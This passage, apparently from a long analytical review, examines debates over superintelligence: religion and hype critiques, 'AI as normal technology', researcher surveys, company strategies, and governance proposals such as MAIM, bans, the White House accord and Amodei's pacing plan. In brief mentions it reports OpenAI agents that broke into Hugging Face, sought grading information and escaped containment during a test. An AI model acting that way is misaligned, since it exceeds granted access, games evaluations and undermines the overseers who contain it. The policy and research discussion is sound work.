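Others compare belief in superintelligence to religion. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) writes about technology "prophets" who present a God-like machine as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Both kinds of belief involve an all-powerful being, an imminent judgement and a small group that foresaw it.

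An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny, dense beginning, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle suspected that the theory was a way to bring religious creation into physics. In the 1960s, radio astronomers found the radiation that such a beginning would have left behind. Yampolskiy makes the same mistake in the other direction when he attributes much of the scepticism about AI risk to researchers whose salaries depend on building AI.

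If a hundred people learned an argument from the same few books and friends, their agreement counts for much less than a hundred independent judgements. Tracing an argument's origins can also draw attention to values that people have stopped noticing. Bostrom's claim that a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs almost any other good depends on counting vast numbers of people who may never exist. Someone who refuses to count them can still fear superintelligence because it might kill everyone alive now, but has less reason to spend heavily on preventing this if the chance of it is very small.

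In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) points out that well-informed people and some successful forecasters take imminent superintelligence seriously, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all as charlatans. He notes that each of their claims combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. A sceptic can therefore agree that AI will do more and more of AI research, but doubt that this will happen within a few years or pack a century of progress into a decade.

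### Power and "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, has become the most influential alternative to thinking in terms of superintelligence. In it, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. Someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations adapt to them. Each step can only happen so fast, and the limits are strictest where mistakes do the most harm. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for example, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

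Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people can decide how much of it to give to a machine. They therefore favour auditing, monitoring and defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They also made the testable predictions that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

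In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) shows how easily the two are confused. He writes that anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many fields would have to call Stalin the most intelligent person in history. The Legg–Hutter measure avoids this result because it tests every agent from the same starting position in each environment, so an agent can't score higher just because it already commands an army. Everyday talk about superintelligence is often less careful to separate intelligence from the power an agent already has.

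Luuk modelled an agent's effect on the world as depending on its intelligence, its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. In this model, an agent with no control achieves nothing, however intelligent it is. In his simulation of digital work, an agent that deliberately chose the best hypothesis nine times in ten finished 8.6 times as fast as one that did so once in ten. When 10 of the 100 possible improvements required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

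But an agent that can break through barriers can gain access that no one granted it, as OpenAI's agents did when they got into Hugging Face. Intelligence, or at least skill at hacking, is one way of getting power. The claim that power matters more than intelligence is therefore good advice about where to put barriers, but it is reassuring only if those barriers hold.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is the fullest answer to the essay. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without involving their hospitals. An intelligence explosion would begin at AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it works. On forecasting, researchers found amateur "superforecasters" who did better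 than professional pundits, whom someone in 1980 might have taken for the human limit. Teams with good software did better still.

The 76% figure is weak evidence of how much doctors rely on AI, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. But the reply is right that hospitals' slow adoption of AI is poor evidence about AI companies.

The two sides also disagree about how to respond to a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project instead compares it to COVID at the start of March 2020, when some people still thought a pandemic too speculative to prepare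 for. The asteroid example supports the AI Futures Project more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because astronomers settled the question by taking a 2% chance seriously enough to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept the measuring, since they want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, but they object to imposing costly restrictions before the results are known.

The 2025 essay argued that AI's effects would be slow even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. But in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still does not expect any laboratory breakthrough to suddenly put everyone out of work.

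In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan wrote that he expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the hard-to-define work between those tasks. He values this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. AI self-improvement without human involvement could remove the bottleneck, and he thinks it would be better to regulate that than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a developer uses. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

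This puts Narayanan closer to his opponents than either side's slogans suggest. If people could lose control of AI through a closed loop, then policy should consider how soon such a loop might start and how strong it might be, which are questions that writers on the intelligence explosion have tried to answer. He and Kapoor still reject much else in their opponents' position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) remarks that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. This applies to their own view too, which is why their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are valuable.

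Part of the dispute is about the word "normal". *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the critics' points about unreliable benchmarks and slow adoption, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan already accepts a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which most people would not call "normal".

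### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Some investors pay for the promise alone, and according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), Recursive Superintelligence reached a valuation of $4.65 billion with fewer than 30 employees and no released product.

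*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge of hype into steps and questions each one. Talk of extinction may not have caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush made more people worry. More investment also does not necessarily distract people from present harms. These objections are reasonable for the boom as a whole, but weaker for a start-up named after superintelligence.

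Many warnings about superintelligence also cannot be explained as advertising. Good had nothing to sell in 1959, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies altogether. Companies that admit to dangerous behaviour can face investigation. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries after the attack on Hugging Face.

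Nguyen and colleagues think talk of "rogue" agents benefits the companies in a different way, because people stop asking about the managers who designed the test and decided how to contain it. They think investigators who adopt this language may end up building the company's defence for it. Popular writing can make this worse. Patel, for example, described the OpenAI agents as a succession of "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to the language but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies need to contain their tests much better.

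An agent's misbehavior does not excuse a company's carelessness. Both can be part of the explanation for an attack, though only the company can be sued. To prevent another attack, engineers have to understand why the agents sought the grading information as well as how they got out.

The idea of superintelligence can also be a reason to race to build it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes a speech to the United Nations in September 2026 in which President Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI and declared that whoever wins it "wins". Bostrom's account of a decisive strategic advantage gives a government a reason to want to be first. But in that account, a superintelligence with the wrong goals defeats everyone, including the country that built it. A leader who cites the advantage without this risk makes the same omission as people who quote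 Good without his condition.

### A sceptical paper one year later

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, brought most of these charges together in November 2025. He argued that sixty years after Good nobody had observed any part of the chain from self-improvement to catastrophe, and that talk of existential risk mainly distracted people from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of computing power. His main factual claims have had mixed fortunes since:

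| Claim in November 2025 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No AI has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement | Still true of a loop without people, but AI now does a growing share of AI research |
| Progress is smooth, with no sign that AI is accelerating it | METR found an acceleration at Anthropic and tentatively credited AI with most of it |
| People devised every major new architecture | Consistent with TasteVal, where the models invented nothing new |
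| Nobody has observed superintelligent misalignment | Still true, but agents have attacked real systems in ways their makers did not intend |
| AI investment is a speculative bubble | Unsettled; investors were still paying billions for companies without products in 2026 |

Even if El Louadi is right about the bubble, we could infer little about the technology from it. The British railway mania of the 1840s ruined many investors, but it also left the country with railways. El Louadi also does not strengthen the claim about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had already found no consistent sign of it in public opinion, and he offers no measurements of what regulators or funders neglected.

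Some of his evidence was weak from the start. He notes that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But by 2025 the best models were answering about nine in ten questions correctly, which left little room for further gains. The share of games won by Ord's chess program levels off for the same reason.

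El Louadi also counts sixty years without an explosion as evidence against one. But Good's argument applies only once machines can do AI research, and for nearly all of that time they could not. Similarly, before Fermi's reactor ran in 1942, his colleagues built a series of smaller uranium and graphite piles that could not sustain a chain reaction. They measured how close each pile came and did not conclude that a chain reaction was impossible.

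## How researchers, companies and governments took up the idea

Bostrom began asking AI researchers about superintelligence while he was still writing his book. Companies later used the word, first to warn people and then to name something they planned to sell. In September 2026, President Trump made "superintelligence" the US government's official name for all AI.

### What researchers expect

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to 549 people and got 170 replies. They asked people to assume that machines could one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years. The median estimates were 10% and 75%.

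*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites the 75% figure as a view held "within the machine learning community", which overstates what the survey found. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, and they were probably keener on the idea than most. Only 29 replies came from the field's 100 most-cited authors, and their median answers were lower.

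AI Impacts has since asked similar questions of much larger groups of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. It defined human-level AI more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Replies | What machines would have to do | Chance within 2 years of human level | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 170 | Greatly surpass every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
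| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 29 | The same | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 in the whole survey | Be vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

AI Impacts set both a higher starting point and a higher end point, so the drop from 75% to 60% does not mean that researchers had become more sceptical. Respondents across the surveys thought that superintelligence would probably not follow within two years but had at least an even chance of following within thirty.

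AI Impacts also asked its survey respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion. It described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 51% of respondents gave the argument at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. In 2022 the figure was 54%, and a slim majority said the same in 2023, when the whole survey had 2,778 respondents. "About even" covered probabilities from 41% to 60%, so some of that majority leaned against the argument. The 2022 respondents were much surer about the longer run, giving a median 80% chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress within thirty years of reaching human level.

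Small changes in wording can shift such forecasts by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 of the transcripts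 contain technical doubts about explosive growth.

Comparing that 20 out of 25 with the 54% doesn't show that opinion has shifted. The interviewers asked about risk, while AI Impacts asked whether an argument was correct, and someone can fear an event they consider unlikely. Field and colleagues also found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They told participants that an explosion meant exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, so those who expected one did not necessarily expect growth faster than exponential.

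In the interviews, most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often thought it would require new breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture in which anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics explained the company researchers' views by saying that believers tend to join the companies, which have investors to impress. Company researchers said that academic reviewers reward criticism and that academics see less of the unreleased work. All of these explanations could be true, in which case neither group's confidence is a good guide to what will happen.

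Leaders at these companies have since predicted when AI research will be automated. Lermen (2026) cites Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of that year. Lermen cautions that such statements come from commercial laboratories and should be read in that context. Both companies are also trying to make these predictions come true, so the statements are plans as well as forecasts.

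### From a warning to a product

Bostrom's book was one influence on the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Three months later he told Musk in an email that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They announced OpenAI that December. In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that the company existed partly to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled AGI.

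Bostrom had argued that one project might get far enough ahead in developing superintelligence to impose its goals on the world. A reader could conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, or that somebody trustworthy should build it first. OpenAI's founders drew the second conclusion, and their company then gave its competitors a reason to develop AI faster.

For years OpenAI named AGI as its goal and mentioned superintelligence mainly as a danger to prepare for, as in its Superalignment programme. That changed in Altman's essays. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In January 2025 he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it. By June he was calling OpenAI "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company", and he wrote that takeoff had started. He described a gentle singularity, in which people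 get used to each wonder before the next arrives. This is close to Christiano's picture of takeoff, though Vinge had used the word "singularity" for the end of the human era.

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It promised to build one product and to sell nothing until that product was ready. Less than a year later, investors valued the company at $32 billion. Sutskever has since changed how he describes the product and the plan. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a superintelligence need not know how to do every job when it is released, and that he imagined something more like a brilliant teenager who can learn any job quickly. This is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, since such a system might at first be worse at accounting than an experienced accountant. Sutskever also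 said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like.

Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang, whose previous company supplied training data to AI developers. A month later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was in sight. He described it by what it would do for its owner, such as help them reach their goals or be a better friend, and contrasted it with systems that a central authority would direct to automate all valuable work. He did not say how capable the system would have to be, so his description could fit either a very good assistant or a system that could outthink its owner at everything.

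Microsoft followed in November 2025 with a team under Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind. Suleyman called his goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and works within limits, without a high degree of autonomy. One of his main examples was a medical superintelligence that would diagnose illness better than doctors. On the Google DeepMind scale, such a system would be Superhuman but narrow, like a chess program, and would not count as ASI. Suleyman admitted that nobody had given him a reassuring answer about how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. His definition avoids that problem by excluding such systems, but it leaves open whether anyone could keep improving a humanist superintelligence without turning it into one of them.

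Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has generally avoided the word "superintelligence". He prefers "powerful AI", which he defined in 2024 as a system smarter than a Nobel prize-winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies. But in a lecture to an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok, reprinted in the newsletter *Import AI 477*, his colleague Clark called it "evident" that the singularity is in its early stages (Clark, 2026).

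Meta hired Wang to build personal superintelligence, but his recent statements sound less like Zuckerberg's letter. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. The latter is Bostrom's idea of superintelligence.

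### Inspection, sabotage or prohibition

Proposals for governing superintelligence also started with the companies. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They thought the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This body would inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies used the results. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grew each year. They did not want to stop development, because they thought preventing superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might need something like global surveillance.

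Governments were more interested in AI that builds AI than in the term "superintelligence". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that a White House memorandum on AI and national security and the European Union's AI Act both highlight such AI as a key concern. Officials can regulate this work without deciding what would count as superintelligence.

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought the idea into military strategy. It defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later joined Meta. Building on Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage, they argued that if one country's superintelligence could dominate the world, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. The rivals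 might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training runs, and could bomb data centres as a last resort. Each government would know this and would therefore hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combined it with controls to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and with investment to keep the United States competitive.

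In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe MAIM as preventive sabotage. That makes nuclear deterrence an awkward comparison, because it threatens a country that launches an attack, while MAIM threatens one that does research. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to relying on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

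The objection is strong because an explosion would be hard to recognise from outside. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's own data and staff, could not establish whether the company's feedback loop could sustain itself. A foreign intelligence service would know less and have more to fear. It could wait for better evidence if it expected an explosion to take a year. But if it expected one to take a month and needed three months to prepare an attack, it would have to start preparing before there was anything to see. MAIM is therefore least stable in a fast takeoff, the case its designers most wanted it for. They reply that rivals will sabotage one another whether or not anyone approves, so governments should at least agree on the rules beforehand. This is a good reason to hold talks about red lines, but a weaker reason to depend on the threat of sabotage.

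In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people had added their names within weeks. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at about the same time, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never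 be built.

Critics objected that the statement gave no way to carry out the ban. Scientists can hardly agree that a system is safe if nobody may build one to study, and any authority strong enough to stop everyone else might end up building it. The signatories can answer that developers should bear the burden of proof, as they do for a new drug. But a drug regulator knows which substance it is judging, whereas a ban on superintelligence needs a line that developers can recognise before they cross it. A forecaster interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete such a limit is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to prevent. For example, a regulator can measure a benchmark score precisely, but a company can stay under the limit and still build something dangerous. Interviewees were split over such red lines, though almost all favoured making companies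 more transparent.

### Three weeks in September 2026

In September 2026 RAND published a strategy for the whole passage to superintelligence. An earlier RAND paper, Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, had set out six possible approaches for the United States and some steps that would make sense under any of them. The new one has seven, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises:

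| Approach | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead the development of AI and suppress rivals |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set thresholds, with verification |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
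| Continuity of society | Build hardened, self-sustaining settlements once every other approach has failed |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe |

RAND recommends none of these strategies for now. The best choice depends on how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether a decisive advantage is possible, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme. Nobody knows the answers, so RAND wants the government to pay for work that keeps its options open, such as safety research, technology to verify agreements, and emergency plans, an approach it calls "Freedom of Action". Clark thinks the government is pursuing acceleration instead, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

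Keeping options open is sensible under this much uncertainty, but if AI companies continue at full speed while the government studies its choices, a moratorium becomes harder to achieve every month. If a fast takeoff is possible, the government also has limited time to act, and RAND itself is uncertain how long.

More than twenty researchers made the point about deadlines directly on 28 September, in a paper from a Cambridge University programme on AI science and policy. Alan Chan was the first author, and the others included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *"The window for action may close"*). They argued that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people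 now do the most advanced AI research, and copies of a capable enough AI could add the equivalent of millions more.

The authors relied partly on the companies' figures for how much research AI already does, which do not measure the strength of the feedback loop. They were careful about the conclusion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they considered an explosion far from certain and listed what might prevent one, including shortages of computing power, diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation and slow training runs. Their case for acting now was that there might be no time later. They made three recommendations:

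1. Governments should find out what is happening. Auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI makes important research decisions.
2. Governments should develop ways to steer or slow an explosion. These include safety requirements for continued development, a speed limit on capability, isolated computers for AI research, a means of shutting down risky experiments, and international agreements with the tools to verify them.
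3. Society should prepare for the effects, with emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of control, and with ways for citizens to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

The first recommendation is the easiest to defend because it would provide much the same information that economists say they need to tell whether the loop can sustain itself. That information would be useful even if the loop can't. A speed limit on capability is harder to write because the measured speed depends on the scale used, as TasteVal's results showed.

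The next day, the White House responded to worries about AI safety with a much lighter measure, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that the accord is voluntary. The accord overlaps a little with the researchers' first recommendation and hardly at all with the second.

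### Superintelligence in law

Also on 29 September, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. Giella explains that the order takes its definition from existing law, so "Super Intelligence" means what Congress had already defined as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This definition covers spam filters, so superintelligence in this sense has existed for decades. People who want to ban superintelligence or be the first to build it therefore have to say which kind they mean.

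Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" changed no statute, and Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law, and according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use the new term only for a system close to "the high bar of super intelligence", which he did not define.

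At least one bill has tried to define superintelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. Under the bill, an artificial superintelligence can work by itself for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people in most fields, and may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to have all three features also counts.

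The bill's definition sets a lower bar for ability than any Bostrom has used. A system that only matches people in most fields is usually called an AGI. The bill compensates by requiring signs of independence, so it would not cover an AI that was far better than everyone at everything but could not alter itself. That requirement makes sense in a law about loss of control, but the concept in the 2025 statement concerns ability alone. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A court applying such a ban could reach opposite results depending on which definition Congress chose.

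### Slowing the loop

Amodei signed the White House accord but called it only "a start". He had already argued for slowing AI development in a September essay. In its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a government power to hold back models that are too dangerous.

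His speed limit is more specific than the September paper's. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build future models. During that time, people could test it for hidden goals. The rule would set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's result rules out singular growth.

Growth could still be very fast. With a 90-day wait and almost no other delay, a company could complete four generations of models a year. If each generation made research 1.5 times as productive, research would be about five times as productive by the end of the year. A company could also weaken the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as significant.

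Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan alone. It will try a 14-day wait as an experiment, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He says no incident caused it.

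In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay would gain two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities continues too. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while Lifland was measuring how much time it gives the world. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but a company can give up half its lead without changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

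Waiting periods do better in Lifland's model. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are medians from very wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement from January 2027. The effect grows later in takeoff because generations get shorter, so the same wait adds proportionally more time to each. A 14-day wait lengthens a four-month generation by about 12% and doubles the length of a two-week generation.

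Lifland welcomes the measures but thinks they fall far short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how long alignment will take than about the size of the danger. Amodei's delays could cover a useful part of the time needed if alignment takes a year or two, but if it takes a decade, a few months will make little difference unless they lead to a longer slowdown.

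### Bostrom on when to build it

Bostrom no longer treats superintelligence as a distant prospect, and said in a 2025 interview that nobody could be confident it would not arrive within a year or two. He also thinks a long delay in building it could be a mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper of February 2026, he compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine, and a superintelligence might provide one.

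His simplest calculation counts only people who already exist. He assumes that they have about 40 years left on average, and that a friendly superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then increase their expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. Waiting is usually better if it makes the technology safer. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, so by this calculation another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

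That condition is easy to meet when safety research advances quickly, and Bostrom expects it to advance fastest once people have the finished system to study. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was therefore to move quickly until such a system exists and then pause briefly before using it fully. Amodei's waiting period is somewhat similar, though it would apply to every generation rather than just the last. Bostrom also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

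Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had already remarked that people who care a great deal about their own survival might want superintelligence soon enough to save them. But the calculation leaves out the vast number of people who might one day live. Bostrom presented it as an analysis of what would be best for people now alive, and did not claim that they are the only ones who matter. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if future people count as much as anyone else, lowering the risk to humanity's future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, waiting another fifty years for the same reduction would be well worth it, provided the wait did not create new dangers.
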